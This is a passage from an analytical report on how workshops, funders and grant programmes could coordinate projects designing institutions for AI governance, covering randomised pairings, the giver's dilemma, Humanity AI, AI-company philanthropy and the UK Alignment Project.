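Workshop organisers can also decide who talks to whom. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a nonprofit funder, does this at its Scialog conferences, which bring together about 50 early-career scientists and ten senior ones for three days. Most participants come back for the next meeting in the series. In *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021), Zajdela and colleagues studied four of these conferences, with 254 participants and 4,897 possible new pairs, and concluded that the conversations the organisers assigned helped determine which teams formed.

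This supports the Harvard result, but less strongly than a second lottery would. If organisers put people together because they look likely to get along, some of those people would have found each other anyway.

A newer study of the same conferences, *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026), looks at teams of three. It distinguishes between groups in which all three people talk together, groups in which all three pairs meet separately, and groups in which only one or two of the pairs meet. Among design projects, Team A could agree with Team B on how a credential shows where someone lives, and with Team C on how it names the operator of an AI agent. Neither conversation would be likely to cover the case of a resident who sends an agent to the citizens' assembly, because that case involves all three designs. A workshop made up entirely of one-to-one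 meetings could therefore miss the most important conflict.

### Partnerships and better designs

Joint applications and co-authored papers are popular outcome measures because they are easy to count, but they are weak evidence of whether an institution would work. The reviewers' scores at Harvard and the journal rankings in political science come closer to measuring quality. These also have limits, since a journal can publish an elegant voting procedure that no city could run.

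Counting partnerships can also understate or overstate coordination. If Team B learns at a workshop that Team A's credential doesn't show where people live, and adds its own check, the workshop has prevented a failure without producing a joint paper. Conversely, thirty people can sign a position paper and continue working on incompatible designs.

Counting changes to designs would be a better measure for this field. An organiser could ask each team for a dated draft before the workshop and another a year later, and record which changes came from something a participant said. Dropping a project because another team is further ahead should also count. Outside reviewers could then compare the two drafts without knowing which came first. Their verdict would still be an opinion, but it would be about the design rather than the number of people who worked on it.

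### A workshop with random pairings

The organizers of a workshop the size of the one in Paris could measure part of its effect with little extra work. Its 25 participants would form 300 possible pairs. Before the meeting, each person would write a page about a current design and what it assumes, for example about who may take part and who is responsible for an AI agent. Everyone would receive all the pages. A computer would choose 75 pairs at random, giving each person six partners. Each chosen pair would talk for half an hour and look for ways in which their designs conflict. Seven rounds would be enough if each person sat out one. The other 225 pairs would serve as the comparison group.

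A year later, someone who doesn't know the pairings would ask which participants had worked together or changed a design because of one another, and check the answers against the dated drafts. The lottery makes the two sets of pairs alike on average, so a clear difference between them would be due to the conversations.

Unfortunately, one workshop could detect only a very large difference. At the Harvard rates, the 75 matched pairs would produce an average of 0.2 partnerships, so the most likely result is none at all. A small group chosen for its common interests should do better. Suppose that 4% of the comparison pairs, or nine of the 225, later work together or change a design. The table shows the chance of a statistically significant result for different effects of the conversations:

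| Rate among comparison pairs | Rate among matched pairs | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7% (the 75% increase seen at Harvard) | About 1 in 5 |
| 4% | 14% | About 4 in 5 |

These figures are optimistic because they treat the pairs as independent. Each participant belongs to 24 pairs, so one unusually sociable person could distort the result. People in the comparison pairs would also talk over coffee, which would make the measured difference smaller than the true effect.

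Organisers could combine data from several workshops. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Harvard's, they would need about 2,300 pairs, or eight workshops of 25 people using the same procedure. Without repeat attendance, that would require 200 people, more than three times the size the Meaning Alignment Institute gave for its network, so many participants would have to attend more than once.

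The organisers of a single workshop could learn more by measuring an outcome that happens often. A week after the meeting, they could ask participants what each of the other designs assumes about identity. If participants answered correctly for 40% of the designs from people they had been paired with and 20% of the rest, the organisers would very probably detect the difference. This would test only whether participants had learned about each other's designs, but teams need to know about a conflict before they can fix it.

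Random pairings also can't show whether the workshop was worth holding, since everyone in the experiment attends. To test that, the organisers could invite 50 suitable people to apply, choose 25 by lottery, and have outside reviewers score all 50 people's designs a year later. This comparison would again detect only a large effect. The average attendee's design would have to score better than about 79% of non-attendees' designs, which is a lot to expect from one day.

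Some organisers will object that they can choose better pairs than a lottery would produce. They could keep most of that advantage by listing 150 promising pairs and choosing 75 of them at random. If the pairs on the list were twice as likely to work together as an average pair, this smaller experiment would have about the same chance of detecting a 75% increase as the one with all 300.

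## How funders coordinate with each other

Teams that decide to make their designs fit together usually need money to do it, and most of that money has to come from funders, who also have trouble coordinating. When two funders like the same project, each may hold back in the hope that the other will pay.

### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, described this problem in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014). Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either finds out that the other plans to pay, they can spend their own money on something else, so both have a reason to keep quiet and wait.

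Suppose a project costs $1 million, and each of two funders thinks it would do as much good as $1.5 million of their next-best grants. If only one funder pays, that funder gains $0.5 million and the other gains $1.5 million. If both offer to pay, they split the cost and gain $1 million each. If neither pays, neither gains anything.

If the two funders decide simultaneously without talking, the only stable outcome in which both follow the same strategy is for each to offer with probability one half. Offering then yields $1 million or $0.5 million with equal chance, and waiting yields $1.5 million or nothing with equal chance, so both are worth $0.75 million on average. The project goes unfunded one time in four, even though either funder would have been willing to pay for all of it.

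Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference guide, describes how a project that every donor likes best can go unfunded, because each donor assumes another will fund it and gives to a second choice instead. A shared database that no design project would pay for alone could easily miss out in this way.

The funders have several ways to avoid the waiting game:

| Arrangement | When the project gets its money | Average gain for each funder | Cost in independence |
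|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding separately | Three times in four | $0.75 million | None |
| Fixed half shares | If both agree on the project and its cost | $1 million | Each has to reveal its plans |
| Matching offer | If the second funder believes the first won't pay alone | $1 million | The first has to be ready to let the project fail |
| Pooled fund | If the fund's committee chooses it | $1 million | Neither can choose or block a grant alone |

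Half shares work well here because both funders value the project equally. If Bob thought it was worth only $400,000, he would refuse to pay $500,000, and Alice would have to offer him a smaller share. That gives him a reason to understate the project's value, like the projects asked to pay for the database. Shares help most with projects that nobody would fund alone. If Alice and Bob each valued this one at $700,000, neither would pay the full $1 million, but each would gain $200,000 by splitting the cost.

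GiveWell faced a harder version of the problem when it and a donor disagreed about how much a charity should get. The donor privately planned to give $1 million to SCI, which treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million well, and the donor thought $8.3 million. If GiveWell had acted on what it knew of the donor's plan, it would have steered other money elsewhere, and SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the giving season, SCI would have received $7.3 million. They settled on $6.8 million, the midpoint of those two outcomes. The donor's $1 million therefore raised SCI's total by only $500,000, but donors would have learned from a less generous deal to hide their plans.

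GiveWell also had to decide when its largest donor, the foundation Good Ventures, should announce its grants. Good Ventures expected to give slightly more than all the individual donors combined. Waiting until the end of the giving season would have let it top up each charity to exactly the right amount, but then other donors' choices would not have changed how much each charity received, so Good Ventures announced its grants first.

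Announcing first protects small donors only within a single year. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium points out that if an unfilled gap carries over to the next year, a large funder can offset small gifts almost completely. For example, suppose a project needs $1 million and a large funder pays half of whatever is still missing each year. If someone else gives $100,000 at the start, the large funder pays $50,000 less in the first year, $25,000 less in the second and $12,500 less in the third. After three years, the gift has brought funding forward but added only $12,500 to the total.

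Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objects to fixed shares for a different reason. He sees no need to treat other donors as opponents when they haven't tried to exploit anyone. His point is fair for a few foundations that know each other well and will meet again next year. Two funders could also agree to take turns funding projects, which saves paperwork.

A matching offer has to be conditional to work. If Alice would pay the full $1 million anyway, Bob's contribution adds nothing to the project, even if her offer implies that it does. Campaigns with matching offers can raise money quickly. According to Fortune (2026), donors to FarmKind, which raises money to fight factory farming, claimed a $250,000 match in less than two days, and the campaign went on to raise $2.3 million. Some of those donors may have been about to give anyway, so these figures don't show how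 much the match brought in.

When funders pool their money, they can't wait for each other to back a particular project, because they all pay before anyone knows which projects will win. But pooling gives them a new reason to wait, since each would like the others to fill the pool.

All of this assumes that funders care only about what gets funded. GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), the notes of a talk with an economist, also considers donors who give for the "warm glow" of giving and so don't want someone else to pay. Two foundations that both want their name on a new institution might fund rival versions of it, leaving the field with too many designs of the same kind instead of too few.

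### Humanity AI

Ten American foundations are trying both a pooled fund and a looser arrangement. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) announced the initiative that October. Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation co-chair it, and the other members include the Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations. The ten foundations plan to spend $500 million over five years so that people outside Silicon Valley have a say in AI's future.

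The members agreed on five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. According to the MacArthur Foundation, each committed to making grants in at least one of these areas and began in autumn 2025. This is aligned grantmaking, in which funders share priorities but make their own grants from their own budgets. Alongside it, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages giving for other donors, runs a pooled fund with a small staff.

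The pool made its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten $500,000 grants to organisations such as the AI Now Institute, the Pulitzer Center and Partnership on AI. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society, for a total of $8 million. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community-led projects, with applications due by 21 October.

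The pool has therefore awarded or announced $18 million, which is 3.6% of $500 million. That percentage understates its role so far, because the initiative has run for only about 14 months. If the foundations spend at an even rate, they should have spent about $114 million by now, and the pool's share of that is about 16%. The pool may also grow, since the launch announcements set no size for it. For now, at least five sixths of the money at that rate would be going through separate foundations, each with its own board.

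This counts as coordination only if the foundations changed their plans. One member could satisfy the agreement with grants for arts organisations and another with grants for schools, without either paying attention to the other. Much of the $500 million might have gone to similar causes without the agreement. Someone could check by comparing the ten foundations' grants before and after October 2025. If the initiative is working, the later grants should include fewer accidental overlaps and more projects that several members fund together.

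Very little of the pooled money has gone to institutional design. The closest is the $3 million for AI Civics, a project on how communities can have a voice in how AI is made and used, which will start with meetings in public libraries. That is 37.5% of the first grants but only 0.6% of the whole commitment. A generous count would also include the grants to the AI Now Institute, the Council on Foreign Relations and Partnership on AI for policy research and joint problem-solving, bringing the total to $4.5 million. None of the grants is specifically for designing and testing a new institution, so the total on a strict count would be zero. Forethought, RadicalxChange, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Meaning Alignment Institute are not on the list of grantees. The foundations' own aligned grants may include more work on institutional design.

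The September call, Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), is not much better suited to the field. It covers education, labour and the arts, but leaves out democracy and security, and it excludes projects that are mainly research. It does give one example that fits well, a coalition of teachers that holds a deliberative assembly to set guidelines for AI in schools. The imaginary Team B, which designs citizens' assemblies, could join such a coalition and apply for up to $1 million. Team C's rules for contracts between AI agents would almost certainly be ineligible, so the pool could not pay the two teams to make their designs compatible.

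### Government and foundations in the BRAIN Initiative

When governments and foundations fund a programme together, the government can contribute far more than any foundation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Repurposing Grand Challenges in Tumultuous Times* cites the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme to develop tools for studying the brain. The White House science office led it at first, with $100 million of federal money. Several private organisations then made large commitments, and the National Institutes of Health has since invested $2.5 billion.

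By 2023, the programme's researchers had mapped more than 3,000 types of human brain cell and produced the first complete wiring diagram of an insect's brain. The article credits the philanthropies with turning a political vision into research programmes that scientists could carry out. It doesn't compare the programme with one that had only government money, so it can't show how much the philanthropies added. The National Institutes of Health would surely have produced some of these results alone with $2.5 billion.

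The initiative also made data sharing a condition of participation. Funders of design projects could do the same without a budget of billions. Each funder could keep control of its own money, and all of them could require grantees to publish test results in a common format. Team B would then know what Team A's credential can prove, even if different foundations had funded the two teams.

Projects designing institutions would find it harder than brain researchers to attract a large government funder. A government has little to lose from the findings of brain research, but it may have to give up some of its own power if it pays for new courts or voting procedures. In AI safety, the British government's Alignment Project has brought governments, companies and charities together to support one grant programme, though it funds research on AI systems more than on institutions.

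### The money expected from AI companies

Humanity AI's funding may soon look small beside a new fund from Anthropic. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The company might use the fund for large donations to charities or for payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI. It has ruled out spending the shares on lobbying or political giving.

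The fund's value depends on Anthropic's share price. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put it at $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. According to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026), the company went public a month later at a value of about $1.5 trillion, or $83 a share. At that price, a 5% stake is worth about $75 billion.

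Anthropic's board can also add another 2% of the shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If it does so after the first such rise, the fund will own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, a stake worth 2.1 times what 5% was worth at the baseline. The fund can therefore grow faster than the company.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's board and owns 26% of the company. Olson valued this stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), OpenAI had recently cut its target private valuation to $1.25 trillion. If the foundation still owns 26%, its stake would be worth $325 billion at that valuation. The foundation's first programmes cover disease, AI resilience (technical ways to reduce AI's risks) and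 civil society. None is specifically for institutional design.

Employees and founders will also have money to give. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, and the company used to match early employees' donations three to one. Many of these donors may use Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which makes grants on behalf of several donors. The most quoted forecast comes from its chief executive, Alexander Berger, who expects about $40 billion a year in new giving if both companies go public and the donors spend 10% of their assets annually (interview in Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

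The forecast rests on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, that the listings will create $370 billion in charitable assets. Only Anthropic has listed so far. Spending 10% of those assets a year would come to $37 billion. But Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* expects new donors to behave like earlier ones and spend closer to the legal minimum. For American private foundations, that minimum is roughly 5% a year, which would come to $18.5 billion. Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company, which has no legal minimum.

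Even $18.5 billion would be enormous relative to the field of institutional design. If the field received 0.1% of it, or $18.5 million a year, that could pay for more than 90 people at $200,000 each, including overheads. That is at least nine times Shallow Review's estimate of the full-time staff working on aligning things other than single AI systems. The field would then be short of people who can do the work. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which introduces a debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, asks whether philanthropy in general has enough talented people to absorb the money.

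Funders would still need to coordinate if they had more money. Several rich funders who all know the same six teams may offer each team more than it can use, or each funder may assume that another has already paid. Berger says Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation work on many of the same issues and share notes. Sharing notes is a minimal form of coordination, but it would be enough to catch both mistakes.

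Coefficient Giving provides closer coordination for the donors who use it. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that more than $200 million of this came from donors other than its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and herself. Because these donors share a research staff, they are less likely to fund the same project by accident but more likely to make the same mistakes.

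### Grants that depend on AI share prices

If research on how to govern AI companies is funded by AI companies' shares, it may lose funding when share prices fall, and researchers may avoid conclusions that would lower those prices. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming dependent on AI companies' valuations. One of the two outside groups that OpenAI asked to analyse the Hugging Face intrusion was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving.

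The danger to budgets is clear from Anthropic's fund, whose expected value fell by a quarter between Olson's estimate and the listing, before it had made any grants. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes a worse case, that of Sam Bankman-Fried. He was a major funder of AI safety and related causes until his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in 2022, which left organisations without grants they had been promised.

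The pressure on conclusions is harder to observe. Suppose a team is considering designing a licensing system that would protect the public but cut the value of AI companies by a fifth. If the team's funder holds only AI shares, it would lose a fifth of its assets if a government adopted the design. The team might realize this without any threat from the funder and choose a different project, leaving no design for anyone else to see.

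Berger replies that the organisations now studying AI safety would not exist without philanthropy. He says that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and that people don't necessarily want AI companies to regulate themselves. He also denies that Coefficient Giving is an "Anthropic Foundation". Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune comes from Facebook. Redwood's grant is therefore weak evidence that money from AI companies' shares already funds those companies' critics.

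Funding that rises with AI valuations may also have an advantage. The institutions matter most if AI becomes powerful quickly, and AI companies will probably be worth most then too. If AI turns out to be less important than investors expect, there will be less money for governing it, but less governance will be needed. This holds only if valuations follow AI's effects on society. A price war between AI companies could cut their profits while their products spread faster.

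Funders can avoid much of the risk to budgets by selling shares before promising grants, or by paying several years of funding upfront. They can also share costs with funders whose wealth comes from elsewhere, such as the Ford Foundation (which has a $16 billion endowment). If AI shares fall by 60%, a project funded entirely from them could lose 60% of its income, while one that gets half its money from other sources could lose 30%. Pooling money from five AI fortunes would not reduce the loss, because all five would fall together.

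Selling a fund's shares in a company would not be enough to remove the pressure on conclusions, because the people who run the fund can still have friends at the company. It would help if people outside the company chose the grants. The OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic fund are both currently in a poor position to offer this, because the foundation appoints the board of the company whose shares it holds, and Anthropic will own its fund outright.

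### Evaluations of joint funding

Most evidence on whether funders achieve more together comes from people with an interest in the answer. Among pooled funds with a record of several years, the European AI & Society Fund is the most like Humanity AI. It began in 2020, supported 60 organisations in 2025, and has raised €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months. Its own *Impact report* found that all of its grantees had significantly increased their policy, technical and communication skills.

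The European AI & Society Fund based these findings on reports its grantees wrote in April 2023. Grantees know their own work best, but they were writing to a funder that would soon decide whether to renew their grants, and it later renewed 21 of them. The finding about capacity also doesn't show that pooling helped, because extra money would increase most organisations' capacity whether it came from one foundation or 18. No independent evaluation of the fund appears to be public.

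One of its programmes shows how much time organisations can spend applying to a pooled fund. In 2023, 159 organisations applied for grants from a budget of €200,000, and seven succeeded. If each application took 40 hours, the applicants spent 6,360 hours in total, and the programme paid out about €31 per hour of that work. A pooled fund saves applicants time if it replaces several separate applications, but not if it attracts many new applicants for a small budget.

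The surveys by the Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit consultancy, cover many more funds. The Gates Foundation paid for the first, which received 97 responses (Bridgespan 2021). It included any body that channels money from several donors, so not all respondents ran pooled funds. According to a later survey, about 200 such bodies together gave between $2 billion and $3 billion in 2021. *The Philanthropic Collaborative Landscape* (Bridgespan 2025) drew on responses from more than 300 such bodies between 2022 and 2024.

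These surveys are useful for measuring the size of the sector but are much weaker evidence of success. In one Bridgespan survey, 90% of respondents said their collaborations had met or exceeded expectations. Disappointed participants may have left before the survey, and those who stayed were judging against expectations they had set themselves. Bridgespan's *Collaboratives as a Philanthropic Asset Class* also notes that funders often hesitate to join, which is hard to reconcile with such high satisfaction unless the satisfied funders are unusual.

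Evidence from grantees also depends on which funds are sampled. In late 2025, the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) helped survey grantees of 21 collaborative funds. The organisers had picked these funds as "bright spots", so the answers could show what good funds do well but not how common such funds are.

In *When Collective Impact Has an Impact* (2018), Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues from the consultancies ORS Impact and Spark Policy Institute tried to gather evidence beyond opinions. They studied 25 local initiatives in the United States and Canada that worked on problems such as homelessness, teenage pregnancy and river pollution. In "collective impact", organisations from different sectors agree on a common agenda and shared measures, with a central staff to support them. Funders were only some of the partners, so the study is indirect evidence about funders who coordinate with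 each other.

Stachowiak and colleagues interviewed two people per site, read documents and scored each initiative on common scales. They then visited eight sites to find out what had caused a documented improvement, such as more homeless people in housing. For each site, they described how the initiative might have led to the improvement, listed rival explanations, and judged which fitted the evidence best. At one site, the rival explanation was that work under way since the 1980s had caused the improvement. The researchers rejected it because that work had achieved little until the initiative brought leadership and money.

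The Collective Impact Forum, which commissioned the study, wrote in a summary that the approach "undoubtedly contributed" to the improvement at all eight sites. But the researchers chose only sites that already had a verified improvement, strong use of the approach, and a plausible connection between the two. Eight out of eight is therefore close to what the selection would produce by itself, and a funder can't use it to estimate how often such initiatives succeed.

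Stachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that they made no comparison with places that used another approach and that they don't prove causation. Their evidence came mostly from insiders. Six foundations paid for the work, and Spark had run the central staff for several collective impact initiatives, although the contract gave the researchers control over their methods. The improvements are outcome evidence because they come from data on whole populations, but the claim that the initiatives caused them rests largely on self-report.

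University researchers Riehl, Henig and colleagues were more cautious in *Building Impact* (2019). They studied eight collective impact initiatives in education between 2015 and 2017, with more than 290 interviews and observations, and concluded that the initiatives were a calming force in their cities and "show promise".

Donors often ask how giving through a collaborative fund compares with giving directly, according to a post published by CEP. Nothing above answers this question. The post lists effects on grantees, whole fields and the donors' own habits, among others, but a donor deciding whether to join a pool would still lack a comparison with direct giving.

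Humanity AI could provide part of the comparison with little extra work. Before the pool's committee chooses among applicants to the open call, each of the ten foundations could privately record which applicants it would fund by itself and how much it would give. Suppose the committee then makes 20 grants. If 18 of the winners were already on some foundation's list for enough money, the pool mostly saved paperwork. If ten were on no list, or were on several lists but each foundation expected another to pay, the pool changed what got funded. The foundations would still have to wait a few years to learn whether the change was for the better.

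## How grant programmes link the projects they fund

An ordinary grant creates duties only between one team and one funder, so projects can end up working alone even when funders agree on which ones to support. A funder who wants teams to take account of each other has to ask for that in the call for proposals, the selection process or the grant agreement.

### Terms that connect grantees

Suppose a foundation wants to fund the three imaginary teams, one designing a credential that proves someone is human, another a citizens' assembly, and the third contracts between AI agents. It could first set every applicant the same problem, such as how a city can let residents send AI agents to a public consultation while keeping a person responsible for each agent. All three teams would have to explain how they establish identity, and a careful reader would notice that their methods clash before anyone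 built anything.

The foundation could also choose proposals that make a good set, instead of those with the highest individual scores. Suppose reviewers give one credential a 60% chance of working, a second credential 55% and a residence check 40%. One working credential is worth $1 million, a second adds nothing, and a working residence check is worth another $1 million. Funding both credentials has an expected value of $0.82 million. Funding the better credential and the residence check has an expected value of $1 million, even though the check scored lowest. But if the check is useless without a working credential, that figure falls to $0.84 million and the choice hardly matters. Reviewers who score each proposal separately will miss both the overlap between the credentials and the check's possible dependence on one of them.

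A grant agreement can require teams to share drafts and test results, including failures. This costs little, but a team can comply by uploading a file that nobody opens. Paying one team to try out another's credential and report what happened would probably do more good.

A joint milestone is more demanding. Teams A and B might get their second payment only when a resident can enter the assembly with the credential. They would have to find out whether their designs work together, but each team's payment would also depend on the other finishing on time. If each team has an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them do is 64% for two teams and 51% for three. The foundation could reduce this risk by paying salaries regardless and reserving a separate sum for the joint test.

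A funder can also hold back most of the money until a project has shown results. This discourages sharing, because teams competing for the next stage have good reason to hide their test results from each other. A funder who wants to hold back money and still encourage sharing could count help given to other grantees among a project's results.

Several recent calls use some of these terms. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make the AI transition safe. It split the problem into parts, such as building leverage and helping the great powers coordinate. But it assessed applications as they arrived, which makes it harder to choose projects as a set, because the first decisions are made before the later applications have been seen. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science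 & Safety Nodes* gives priority to projects that want to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, so its grantees at least meet. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), a call for ways to involve the public in decisions about AI, asked all applicants how they would evaluate their process in light of a common list of factors. That could make results easier to compare, though it didn't require teams to work together.

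### The Alignment Project

The closest well-documented case is a programme that funds alignment research rather than institutional design. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

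According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and would average about £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the full £27 million.

One of the 60 belongs partly to institutional design. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using mechanism design to work out the "rules of the game" around AI systems in use. They are also studying what such systems should remember and forget, a choice that designers of human institutions don't have.

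The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the programme's common problem as two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The institute then breaks these down into questions for each discipline and suggests that readers go directly to their own. This is a sensible way to recruit a mathematician who has never thought about AI safety, but it does little to show her that an economist is working on the other half of her problem.

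The programme gave applicants more help during selection than most programmes do. Each shortlisted team was to spend four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor" from the programme, and a panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the result. The five published criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and the strength of the team. None of them covers what a proposal would add to the others. The innovation criterion favours work that goes beyond incremental improvements, which could count against a team that wants to make two existing designs work together. The panel may still have informally sought a balanced mix of projects, since the winners come from fields as different as learning theory and cognitive science.

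In the UK AI Security Institute's guidance, *How to apply*, nearly all the links after the award are between a project and its funder. They include a kick-off meeting, possible check-ins with the research sponsor, milestone reports and a final evaluation. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after receiving a report. The guidance doesn't mention joint milestones or a duty to share results with other grantees, so any such links would have to come from the funding agreement or informal contact.

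The sponsors could supply much of that contact. A sponsor who looks after ten projects knows both projects in each of the 45 possible pairs, and can tell one team that another has already tried its idea. This takes little effort, but it depends on the sponsor's memory and leaves out pairs of projects that have different sponsors.

The programme also had a conference. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, invited specialists in software verification to apply for places at a three-day meeting in London that October (Irving 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). He wanted to bring experts from complexity theory and other fields into safety research. The institute had scheduled its funding decisions for November, so the conference could introduce likely applicants to each other but not bring grantees together.

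The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project's first awards on 20 February 2026 and said that a second round was due. The UK AI Security Institute planned to take applications that summer. Its page *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. A funder that wants its grantees to build on each other's results needs later rounds, because the first grantees have few results to share when they apply.

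Irving and others who ran the programme have set up a large nonprofit, Resolution, with researchers from the alignment organisation Timaeus. There appears to be no public evidence that this is why the second round didn't happen, but their reasons for founding Resolution amount to a criticism of linking separate organisations. They argue that if superintelligence is three years away, groups that share ideas every six months get six exchanges. They would rather put several lines of research in one organisation, where people talk every day, and let each research director choose their own direction and staff.

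This argument has less force for institutional design. A few people can often combine two alignment theories at a whiteboard, but a credential and an assembly also have to suit a city, a court and the people who use them. Merging teams also gives up some independence. Mia Glaese of OpenAI told Computer Weekly that her company supported the Alignment Project because the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Resolution's founders think AI companies have concentrated their safety research on too few approaches, and admit that their own organisation could do the same.

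### Six institution designs and a hackathon

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, has paid directly for institutional design. In 2024, its *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI* sought designs for institutions that could keep the world stable whether there were no AGI projects, one, or several. That July, the institute announced six winners, who received $15,000 each, and ten grants on AI and development goals, chosen from 130 entrants across the two tracks (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The six designs cost $90,000 in total, less than a fifth of the average Alignment Project grant.

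The call had one of the features of a portfolio. The institute asked applicants to say which scenario their design suited, in the hope of getting a balanced sample, and it more or less succeeded:

| Grantee | Design |
|---|---|
| Justin Bullock | A global AGI agency run by governments and companies, under the UN and the engineering body IEEE |
| Haydn Belfield | An international inspection agency, paired with a "CERN for AI" that would train the most advanced models |
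| Joel Christoph | A UN organisation that would enforce a moratorium and then build a single AGI |
| Joshua Tan | A network of publicly funded laboratories building several safe AGIs |
| José Villalobos Ruiz | A treaty prohibiting misaligned AGI |
| Katharina Zuegel | A certification scheme for AI modelled on Fair Trade |

Several of these designs needed the same parts. Belfield's agency would inspect computing facilities, and only countries that signed up to safe practices could import large numbers of chips. Christoph's moratorium would also need inspectors, and a treaty to give them powers. Villalobos Ruiz was comparing existing treaties on dangerous technologies to find out how a new one should work. Christoph could have used that comparison, and Villalobos Ruiz could have tested his ideas on Christoph's organisation.

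In its call, the institute did not ask grantees to link their projects. It judged applications on the researcher's record, originality, what the work would add to knowledge about coordination problems, and how well it covered the risks. Grantees could spend the money as they liked. They had to finish a paper by 13 September, two months after the announcement and about four months after the institute planned to notify them, so they would have had little time to read five other drafts.

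Two of the designs are easy to trace. One is *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025), which describes the agency in detail and then gives ten challenges to it, including the concentration of power, resistance from companies and the limits of its democratic accountability. Listing a design's weak points makes it much easier for other teams to work on them. There is no sign that the funder then paid anyone to do so.

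Zuegel works at the Forum on Information and Democracy. In the month when the grantees' papers were due, the forum published a plan for voluntary certification of AI that serves the public interest (Forum on Information and Democracy, 2024). Two months later, it discussed the idea with AI companies, researchers and a board member of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber (Forum on Information and Democracy, *Paris Peace Forum Event*, 2024). Designers need this kind of follow-up, since the council has decades of experience with a scheme that companies can refuse to join. The grant was only partly responsible, because the idea came from Marta Cantero Gamito, a law professor who had served on one of the forum's earlier working groups (Forum on Information and Democracy, *Paper release*). It is less clear what became of the other four designs.

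The Future of Life Institute also held a two-day hackathon with the Foresight Institute in February 2024, where teams designed institutions for advanced AI. *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2024) describes the three winners. The Flourishing Foundation, which wanted technology companies to measure well-being instead of engagement, won $10,000. The Global Deliberation Coordinator, which would convene representative samples of the world's population to advise governments and companies, won $5,000. The Transformative Simulations Research Institute, which would use war games and role play to study how people might respond to advanced AI, also won $5,000.

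That May, Duettmann and Erkers wrote that all three were being "incubated into real-world institutions". It is unclear how much progress any of them made, and $5,000 covers little of the cost of founding an organisation.

The two programmes could have connected their projects through work that each project needed anyway. The simulation team needed institutions to simulate, and within five months the same funder was paying for six designs. For perhaps another $10,000 per design, each grantee could have watched players try to defeat their institution, for example by cheating Belfield's inspectors or taking over Bullock's agency. The deliberation team could have asked a sample of the public which of the six designs they would accept.

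### Programme models from other fields

Funders in medicine and energy have done more to connect their grantees, and some of their methods would suit institutional design better than others. Applying these methods is difficult because most designs for AI institutions have no buyer and no agreed way to test them.

Cancer Grand Challenges, a partnership between the US National Cancer Institute and the charity Cancer Research UK, does most of its coordination before awarding grants. It holds international sessions to collect problems, narrows them down with researchers, governments, funders, patients and health care providers, and gives interdisciplinary teams pilot funding. One such exercise produced seven priorities. Issues in Science and Technology says the teams made discoveries that ordinary funding would have missed, but offers no comparison.

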